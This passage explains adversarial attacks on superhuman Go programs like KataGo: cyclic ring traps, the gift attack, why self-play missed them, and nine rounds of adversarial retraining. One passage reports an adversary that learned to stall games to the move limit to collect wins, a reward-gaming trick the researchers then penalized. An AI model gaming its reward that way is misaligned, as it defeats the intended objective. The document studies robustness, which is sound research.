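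|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The attack works at least as well without the hand-written rule. The last two rows are less certain than the others because each is based on only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at a million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference could be chance. To finish the ten-million-visit games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also split each search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker.

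Search still helps much less against the adversary than against ordinary opponents. Latest needs only 512 visits per move to be superhuman in ordinary play, but with eight times as many it wins fewer than 3 in 100 games against the adversary. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo loses most of its games against the adversary.

With more search, KataGo might win more often without judging rings any better, because it might build fewer of them or play moves that the adversary did not expect. Wang and colleagues therefore tested its judgement directly. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary while searching 1,600 visits per move, and the expert picked the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. They then searched these positions for longer.

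| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search corrects many of these errors, but with about 300 times the original computation. However, the earlier adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much longer searches, and its traps took more moves to close. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the adversary captured the ring. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

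A few extra moves matter a great deal, because the value network misevaluates the position until the ring is captured. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search them again with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary's training history fits this explanation. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating Latest when Latest played without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, often without a ring. This attack almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits, because KataGo's mistake usually came just before the capture. The adversary switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps. It began to win consistently against longer searches only near 500 million steps, when its captures took at least three moves to complete.

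A better attacker could have won more often. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Its search had modelled KataGo as a player without search, so it predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. Simulating between 10 and 100,000 visits of KataGo's search was enough to find the right move in all five positions. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92%.

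### Attacks by other teams

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, independently developed a similar attack to measure how badly a program can lose. They freeze one player, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the frozen player as part of the environment. The best policy in that environment is by definition the *best response*, the strategy that does best against this particular opponent. Like Wang and colleagues, they query the frozen player's policy inside the tree search.

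Their Go victim was a private reproduction of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched 800 visits per move. The victim's strength is uncertain because it never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it with several programs of known strength, and their estimates range from around the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman.

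The 65% figure is therefore weaker evidence about superhuman play than the results against KataGo. Still, a different team was able to exploit a different AlphaZero-style program, even at 800 visits. The lower figure does not establish that AlphaZero is more robust than KataGo, because the two teams trained their attackers differently.

Lan and colleagues searched for positions that the program would misplay instead of training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that changed neither the best move nor who was winning. In one example, Black could capture a large white group. After they added two such stones, KataGo with 50 visits saved four black stones instead of making the much larger capture.

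To check that the added stones were irrelevant, they used a stronger KataGo search of 800 visits and gave it the original best move as a hint. The table shows how often they found a position in a game where the added stones made KataGo choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The 19 games came from AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
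|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Very short searches were no safer than the network alone, but searches of 50 visits helped considerably. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm every mistake that the networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, which tended to be subtler.

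Wang and colleagues object that these positions could not arise in a real game against KataGo. The network sees the recent moves as well as the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into these positions.

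Lan and colleagues' own results strengthen this objection. The attack on KataGo's choice of move often worked because the network relied too heavily on the most recent moves. In the example above, the network found the right move again once the researchers changed which move came last. When they averaged the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of attacks that added a single stone fell from 84% to 58%. Some of the errors therefore come from an artificial move history, not the arrangement of stones. The experiment shows that KataGo makes serious mistakes in positions close to ordinary ones, but training an adversary is the only way to show whether an opponent can bring those mistakes about.

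### Beating other programs, and people doing it by hand

The cyclic attack sometimes beats other programs too, which suggests that it doesn't just exploit some accident of Latest's weights. Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against Leela Zero, with up to 40,000 visits per move, and against ELF OpenGo, with 80,000. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The best human players almost never beat either program at such settings. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and those predictions were often wrong.

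These low win rates leave open whether the other programs resist the attack or the adversary is too closely fitted to KataGo. Human players provided better evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture rings without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. On the public Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program run by someone else and the strongest one available there at the time.

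Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

A person can learn the attack from game records, so it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or a precise pattern of stones. An attacker also needs no access to the program under attack, because they can find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one. Leela Zero's resistance to the automated adversary was therefore poor evidence that it was safe.

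### Why the adversary is not a better player

KataGo beats strong humans and the adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of circle, called *non-transitivity*, as in rock-paper-scissors, to rule out the possibility that the adversary plays better Go than KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and also beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

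The adversary's search still modelled these human opponents as KataGo without search, which may have made it lose some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attack was already sensitive to changes in the opponent. The final adversary did badly even against a very early KataGo network that was far weaker than Latest.

Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate would place it about 620 points above a KataGo that is itself well above the best human, yet the adversary's results on KGS were those of a beginner.

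Some researchers had expected such circles to disappear among strong players. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued that results in real games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. That may hold for players trained in similar ways, which tend to reach familiar positions when they play each other, but it does not hold for an opponent trained to move the game into unfamiliar ones.

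## Why self-play left these errors in place

Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that amateurs can almost always defend against the cyclic attack, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring first. After more than 50 million games against itself, KataGo still had not learned to do this reliably.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the victim, KataGo, which estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the games it lost. A 99% prediction for the side that goes on to lose has a cross-entropy error of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, compared with 0.69 for calling the game even. KataGo's average error stayed high for most of these games and fell to the level of ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

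They also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but at layer 26 a few channels (sets of values, one for each point on the board) differed sharply. A later KataGo network trained on ring positions differed from the original in similar channels when both evaluated the same ring.

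So the network responds differently to a ring, at least late in its computation, and these channels are probably related to the misjudgement. The comparison does not show that they cause it. Testing that would take an experiment like the one Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela, in which they changed the activations and checked whether the network's move changed.

### How a network could miscount a ring

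David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion of the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked is convolutional, so information from a distant point on the board has to travel step by step through many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total arriving from the east and sends the result west, and does the same in the other directions. This gives the right answer in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so that each stone adds its liberties again on every pass.

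The small black ring in the previous section's diagram has sixteen stones and one liberty. If the totals move one stone per layer, then after 32 layers they have gone around the ring twice in each direction, and most stones have a count of four liberties. If the ring were broken, the totals would stop at the two ends and the count would be one.

A correct method has to track which stones it has already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places their code has visited, so the code works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game.

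A miscount of eyes would explain KataGo's confidence better than a miscount of liberties. A group with two eyes never dies, so if the network counted one eye twice, its training would lead it to be nearly certain that the group was safe. A high liberty count should leave some doubt, because a group with many liberties can still die.

Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but keep the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. One participant in the discussion doubted the theory because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a surrounded group shares liberties with the stones around it. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo fails consistently only when there is a large ring. The late divergence at layer 26 is also consistent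 with information needing many layers to travel round the ring, though it doesn't test the counting method directly.

The other half of Wu's explanation is that large rings are rare. He estimates that rings not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, a rough figure based on professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years. KataGo's response to new training data supports this estimate. The project started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, and within two months many of the network's predictions on such positions had shifted dramatically. That would be surprising if rings had already been about that common.

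A situation that arose in only 0.1% of games would still appear in 50,000 of 50 million. But those games would account for a tiny share of the training loss, and if a simple counting method worked in the other 99.9%, there would be little to gain from learning a more complicated one.

Wu has since argued that skill at ordinary capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, carries over too little to make up for the shortage of rings in self-play. The right move in a ring fight depends on the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how big that eye is, the condition of the group inside, and how many liberties each group has. Ordinary races vary just as much, but self-play explores them well. KataGo is left with many separate flaws in ring fights, some in positions that people find simple.

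Wu put his confidence in the general account, convolution combined with scarce data, at more than 70%.

### What an error needs to survive training

Self-play has several ways to correct a mistake, so one that lasts through millions of games must get past all of them. Three conditions together make this possible:

- Self-play seldom reaches the positions, so they have little influence on training.
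- Both networks misjudge them. If the policy network gave the refutation a high prior, the search would try it early. If the value network rated the resulting positions correctly, the search would keep returning to it.
- The refutation lies beyond the search, so too few visits get past the positions that the network misjudges.

The results of self-play games rarely expose such an error, because both players share it.

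The cyclic error meets all three conditions. Rings are rare, the policy network leaves them undefended while the value network rates them as safe, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions that Wang and colleagues had it search with a billion visits.

The second error that Tseng and colleagues found, in a KataGo network from December 2023, is much shallower. Their "gift attack" exploits it using the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. Normally, KataGo could capture one stone back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal. The adversary then brings one of its dead groups back to life.

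The gift would not help KataGo even if the recapture were legal. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids, but when Wu examined these positions, he found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions. He says the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape also comes up fairly often in ordinary games after a different order of moves, and is then harmless. His best guess is that the network learned from these cases that the shape is always safe. Unlike rings, then, the shape is fairly common, and only the exception that makes it dangerous is rare.

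Both networks misjudge the gift for only two or three moves, so more search corrects this error more easily than the cyclic one. The adversary still won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. Whether search finds a refutation therefore depends on how many visits it takes to find, as well as how many moves long it is. Search can miss a three-move line if the policy network gives those moves low priors. Correcting the passing error took only 32 visits.

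*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a small network on rare patterns that no adversary had set up. In life-and-death problems, one player has to save a group and the other has to kill it. The network was trained on 2.5 million self-play games that started from problems in one book, then tested on problems from another. The study analyses seven of the test problems in detail.

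Three of the seven problems involve *ishinoshita* ("under the stones") or a very similar pattern. In this technique, a player lets the opponent capture stones and then plays in the space they leave behind to capture stones in return. The network badly misjudged positions in two of these three problems. In one, Black can live, but after a correct move by Black, the network gave White a value of 0.99, or a 99.5% chance of success. In the other, White can live, but the network gave Black a value of 0.99.

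In the problem where White can live, the policy network was less wrong than the value network. It ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 0.11. As the search continued, its average value for Black fell from 0.99 to −0.95. The solver examined 251,137 positions to solve this problem and 522,342 to solve the other. Reusing already proved patterns from a table reduced these counts to 22,992 and 46,557.

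Search could correct these errors because the solver stops as soon as it can prove that the group is safe or the opponent has captured it. Many lines therefore end in a result that comes from the rules rather than the network, which is rare in the middle of a full game.

Shih and colleagues suggest that the network may have erred because it saw too few examples of the pattern. They chose the seven problems for their interest, so the study doesn't measure how common such errors are. It does show that a network trained by self-play can be almost certain and wrong about a rare pattern, even after training only on life and death.

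### Are convolutional networks to blame?

Other programs besides KataGo misjudge rings. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open reimplementation of AlphaZero, and all three made massive errors on ring positions. All four programs use convolutional networks and learned through AlphaZero-style training, so either the architecture or the training could be the cause.

If convolutional networks make these errors because they judge groups too locally, a network that can connect distant points directly should do better. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues then trained a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. The final network had 16 layers. Training took about 563 GPU-days and used only self-play games from this network and its smaller predecessors.

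With 65,536 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of the best human professionals. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. But at the same setting, it lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained further against it. Pelrine also beat it by hand with a cyclic attack. In one of its losses to the adversary, the transformer captured the stones inside its ring, but the adversary played back into the empty space, built a new group there, and eventually captured the ring.

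The adversary in this attack started from the one that had beaten KataGo and was trained for another 409 GPU-days, somewhat less than it took to train the transformer. In total, its training took more than four times as much computation as the transformer's.

As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in much the same way as the transformer. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited is not specific to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more resistant at equal strength.

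The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to analyse a group that winds across the whole board. A smaller board should then make the task easier, but the transformer still misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, even with 512 visits. They think a few more layers would make little difference, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

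An older weakness also seems to have returned in the flying dagger, a complicated opening sequence that earlier Go programs misplayed. KataGo's developers had corrected this with hand-made training positions, which the transformer's training did not include. *Vision transformer*, the researchers' online collection of its games, describes how the transformer fell behind in this sequence against the professional Ryan Li and lost. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the sequence. A single loss is weak evidence, but it suggests that self-play can leave the same gap in two different kinds of network.

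Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong human players. They then took 24 positions from Wang and colleagues' games in which the ring had already formed, and had each network play the original adversary 30 times from each position.

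| Network | Trained on | Adversary | Starting position | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 65,536 visits | Self-play | Trained further against it | Empty board | 78% |
| Vision transformer, 512 visits | Self-play | Original | Empty board | 2.5% |
| Convolutional network | Human games | Original | Ring already formed | 70.44% |
| ResTNet | Human games | Original | Ring already formed | 23.91% |

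The two bottom rows are a fair comparison between designs. The hybrid learned to handle rings much better from the same games, so the design matters. But its 23.91% is weak evidence of how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The vision transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, which won only 2.5% of games, until Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary.

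ResTNet still evaluated rings poorly. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own the points in these positions at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and predicting 0 for every point gives an error of 1. The convolutional network averaged 2.58 and ResTNet averaged 1.07, so ResTNet made far fewer confident mistakes but did no better on average than predicting 0 for every point.

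Together, these experiments show that the cyclic error can occur without convolution, although convolution may make it worse. Wu's point about scarce data still holds, since the transformer's self-play probably contained few rings too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. Their experiment does not test this directly, because they trained the transformer only by self-play.

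The KataGo project has since released a transformer network of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements in ordinary play do not indicate how the network would fare against a newly trained adversary.

### Why the theory of self-play offered no protection

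Some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite work by Brown (1951) and by Heinrich and colleagues (2015). In Brown's method, fictitious play, a player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of all the strategies played so far:

$$b_{t+1} = \arg\max_b\, u(b, \bar{\pi}_t), \qquad \bar{\pi}_{t+1} = \bar{\pi}_t + \frac{b_{t+1} - \bar{\pi}_t}{t+1}$$

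Here $\bar{\pi}_t$ is the average strategy after $t$ rounds, $u(b, \bar{\pi}_t)$ is the average result of playing $b$ against it, and $b_{t+1}$ is the best response to it. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching.

The average matters because the latest strategy may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to the strategy that beats their previous one cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The average of these strategies approaches one third of each move, which no strategy can beat.

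KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in two ways. It uses the current network and a sliding window of recent games, not an average of every strategy so far. More importantly, it never computes a best response. The search improves on the current policy, but that policy's priors guide the search, so it is unlikely to find a strange plan that takes a hundred moves to carry out.

The cyclic adversary is much closer to a best response. Training it against a series of frozen KataGo networks took 2,223 GPU-days, and fictitious play would require training a new opponent like it in every round. Doing so would still only approximate the method in the proofs, because nobody can compute an exact best response in a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

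In practice, self-play removed some of KataGo's weaknesses while others appeared. An early version of the adversary, trained against an early KataGo network, did not work well against later networks. The finished adversary beat Latest and a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not the early network.

A network's design can help keep these errors in place. One participant in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that cannot learn to recognise rings in general. It might learn to avoid them in one corner after losing there, then lose in another corner and forget the first lesson while learning the second. More training would then move the weakness around the board without removing it.

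Other training methods come closer to meeting the conditions of the proofs. Some keep a population of different opponents, including players trained to find the main player's weaknesses, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they require more computation.

Czarnecki and colleagues claim that play becomes more transitive as it gets stronger. This must be true of perfect play in Go, because no opponent can outplay a perfect player. But transitivity protects a program only if its play is close enough to perfect, and a high rating does not establish that. Although KataGo's rating is far above any human's, it comes from games against opponents that rarely test its judgement of rings. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst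 cases".

The self-play runs by Tseng and colleagues provide direct evidence that networks can get stronger without becoming more resistant to attack. Both the transformer and the convolutional control became vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary early in training, and they became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. This may be partly because weaker networks play too differently from KataGo for the adversary to lead them into its trap.

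## What retraining on the errors repaired

If KataGo misjudges rings because self-play almost never produces them, the obvious repair is to add rings to the training games. The project began doing this in December 2022, and the program eventually stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary. But researchers then trained new adversaries that beat every repaired version they tried, usually with a slightly different ring.

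### Starting games from ring positions

Tseng and colleagues report that by late 2023, KataGo started 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that ordinary games rarely reach, including some from the flying dagger opening. To repair the ring error, the project added hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. At first, 0.08% of games began from these positions. Online Go players then found more kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as the project added them.

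A game that starts from an empty board has to pass through dozens of unlikely moves before a ring is in danger, but one that starts with the ring nearly surrounded may be only a few moves from the capture, which the search can then find. When one side captures the ring, the result contradicts the value network's confident estimate, and training corrects the estimate. The network can then detect the danger a little earlier, so the search can find the capture from positions further back in the game.

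In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, KataGo's creator, describes using a more extreme version of this method on a single position. The position is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an early-1700s collection of Go problems. One player has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left, but an opponent who captures it at the wrong moment ruins their own position in a larger fight. This is so rare in ordinary games that a normally trained program is "basically hopeless" at the problem. Wu trained a network for a week on games that all started from this position. About halfway through, it began to find moves he had not seen in any earlier analysis. So self-play can teach a network about a very rare situation if someone supplies the position.

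Rings took longer to repair. The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but it eventually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had trained on ring games for five months. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The original had won about 97% against the unrepaired network at the same setting.

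### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a full year. To encourage a different kind of attack, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, this adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the superko rule stops it from recapturing. The adversary's whole training used about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

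Partway through, the adversary had found a less interesting trick, which was to drag games out with long fights over repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it might be winning games it would have lost if play had continued, so they counted these games as losses. This cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. Penalizing them more than any normal loss reduced it to zero.

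One game in *Positional adversarial training*, an online collection from the same project, shows how slowly the finished attack works. KataGo puts its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary later places stones inside KataGo's territory, where they should eventually die. At move 206, KataGo offers two stones for the first time, which does no harm yet. After move 263, the adversary has one eye at the top of the board, and if KataGo offers more stones there, the adversary can make a second. KataGo does so at move 344, and a group that should have been dead comes back to life. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

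After the researchers disclosed the attack, Wu examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the ring training had not caused this error. Nobody had noticed it until someone trained an adversary that did not start out building rings.

### Two more ring attacks

The December 2023 network still lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary that had won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, and kept switching its opponent to the latest KataGo version. The resulting "continuous adversary" won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which the researchers take as a sign that KataGo's training had reduced the number of rings that work against it.

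In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. This repair worked faster than the first one. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. This took only 293 GPU-days beyond those already spent on the adversary it started from, and its opponent never used more than 1,024 visits per move during training. They named it the big adversary because it builds larger, more elongated rings. It won 75% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move and 56% at 65,536. The table shows the adversaries' win rates as KataGo continued training on these errors.

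| KataGo network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original | – | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| December 2023 | Continuous | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | Big | – | – | 35% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 0% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Continuous | – | 3% | – |
| May 2024 | Big | – | 75% | 56% |

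The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it did better against it than the continuous adversary, which had been trained to beat that network. The December 2023 network was therefore already weak to large rings when the researchers found a narrower weakness in it. They also did not find the full extent of the May 2024 network's weakness, because the big adversary was still improving when they stopped training it to save computation.

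Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired KataGo by hand at 100,000 visits, tried all three new attacks on the December 2023 network. His results roughly measure how much harder the repairs made it for a person to beat KataGo. His gift attack worked only when the network used one visit per move, and failed at 256 and 512. With the continuous adversary's ring, he won at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. The big ring was much easier, and he won at 4,096 visits on his third try.

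Pelrine finally made the continuous adversary's ring work by using a distraction. In his earlier attempts, KataGo had responded to the danger in time. In the game he won, he played a move that obviously threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, but also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere.

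### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each of KataGo's repairs responded to an attack that someone had already published or disclosed, and used only a small share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort would eventually leave no attacks to fix. They started with the unrepaired KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the victim and the adversary alternately for nine rounds.

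In each round, the victim first trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The researchers chose this mix because, in preliminary tests, too many games against the adversary weakened the victim's ordinary play and too few slowed its learning of a defence. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. Unlike KataGo's repairs, this method doesn't need an expert to write positions by hand.

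The victim soon learned each defence and won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits per move. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary otherwise played weakly, and the victim remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

With at least 16 visits, the victim also usually beat all the earlier adversaries. Its training data still included the games from every earlier round. This rules out one worry from the previous section, that a network might learn to handle rings in one place while forgetting how to handle them in another.

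Yet the final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including everything it inherited from earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as the victim's. Every adversary attacked a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and, above all, the group inside. The first adversary put a small living group there, the second a very large one, and the last a compact diamond of stones. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the victim had to learn each variation more or less separately.

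In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary made little progress and did poorly whenever the victim used 16 visits or more. But the adversary from round 9 beat the victims from all the earlier rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Anyone who had stopped after round 8 might have wrongly concluded that the victim was nearly safe. The researchers think the weaker adversaries had got stuck improving the first plan that partly worked. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence of safety unless there is reason to think the attacker searched well.

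The team trained two more adversaries to test the final victim against attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One, the atari adversary, started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack. The researchers named it after the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, normally a very secure way to connect stones, and then threatens to split one of the joints. When the victim protects the joint, it fills the ring's last spare liberty and loses the whole ring. Capturing almost any of the adversary's exposed stones would have saved the ring.

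The other, the stall adversary, started from the finished original adversary and learned to pass on its first few moves before building its ring.

| Adversary | Training, GPU-days | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final adversary of the nine rounds | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

The atari adversary used less than 5% of the victim's training computation, but it stopped working once the victim searched more. These adversaries use 600 visits per move, but searching more than the victim can't be the main reason they beat victims using 512 visits. Without any search of their own, the gift, atari and stall adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games against these victims.

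### What the defender gained

Stopping a known attack took much less compute than developing the next one. Training the victim took between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round, and training the next adversary took between 238 and 1,195. Over the nine rounds, defence used 282 GPU-days and attack used 5,114, about 18 times as much. The team estimates that it wasted 420 of the attack GPU-days in round 4 on a badly chosen sequence of opponents.

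This ratio favors the defender less than it seems to, because a defender who trains this way has to train an attacker as well as the victim. The victim can't learn to stop an attack that nobody has found. An outside attacker can also wait until training is over, and needs only one attack that works on the finished program.

To judge whether new attacks had become more expensive, Tseng and colleagues define a program's resistance as the least computation that would be enough to train a successful adversary. If $q$ is the share of games the adversary must win, this is

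$$C_q = \min\{\text{training cost of } o \;:\; P(o \text{ beats the program}) \ge q\},$$

where $o$ ranges over adversaries that use no more computation per move than the program itself. Nobody can calculate this minimum, but every successful attack sets an upper limit on it. For the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, the original attack shows that $C_{0.97}$ is at most 2,223 GPU-days. For the final victim of the nine rounds, the best known attack at that setting took 7,337 GPU-days and won only 59% of games.

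After retraining, the researchers' attack method therefore needed at least three times as much compute to beat a program that searches deeply, and it worked less reliably. A better method might need much less. The gain from retraining also depends on the amount of search. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo. Attackers can also build on their own earlier work. The big adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network.

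The nine rounds also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired KataGo beat it in 66% of games, and the team estimates the difference at 107 Elo points. Training against adversaries may not explain all of this loss, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

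None of the repaired programs passed a test based on human judgement. A program fails the test if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably save a game that the program would lose. An amateur could do this against every attack in these experiments. In the gift attack, for example, the amateur only has to avoid offering the gift.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable on them. He again attributes the difficulty to the number of features that can affect a ring fight. Even eight features with three possible values each would give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations. A person can often grasp the principle from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples from across the whole range, and some combination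 will always be missing.

### Remedies that nobody has fully tried

Since the nine rounds spent most of their computation on finding attacks, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find them with less computation. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the network's activations directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that causes the error, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Relaxed adversarial training, for which they cite Christiano, lets the attacker supply a stand-in for a failing input when a complete one would be too hard to construct. Neither method has an obvious check, comparable to the rules of Go, that the failure could happen in a real game.

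Another option is to train against a population of opponents, as mentioned in the previous section. One such method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a collection of players. In each round, it finds a mixture of them that is hard to exploit, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds the new player to the collection. This might discover rings without human help. But training each new player would probably take about as much compute as training a cyclic adversary, which took an average of 568 GPU-days per round in the experiment above, even with a head start from the previous round.

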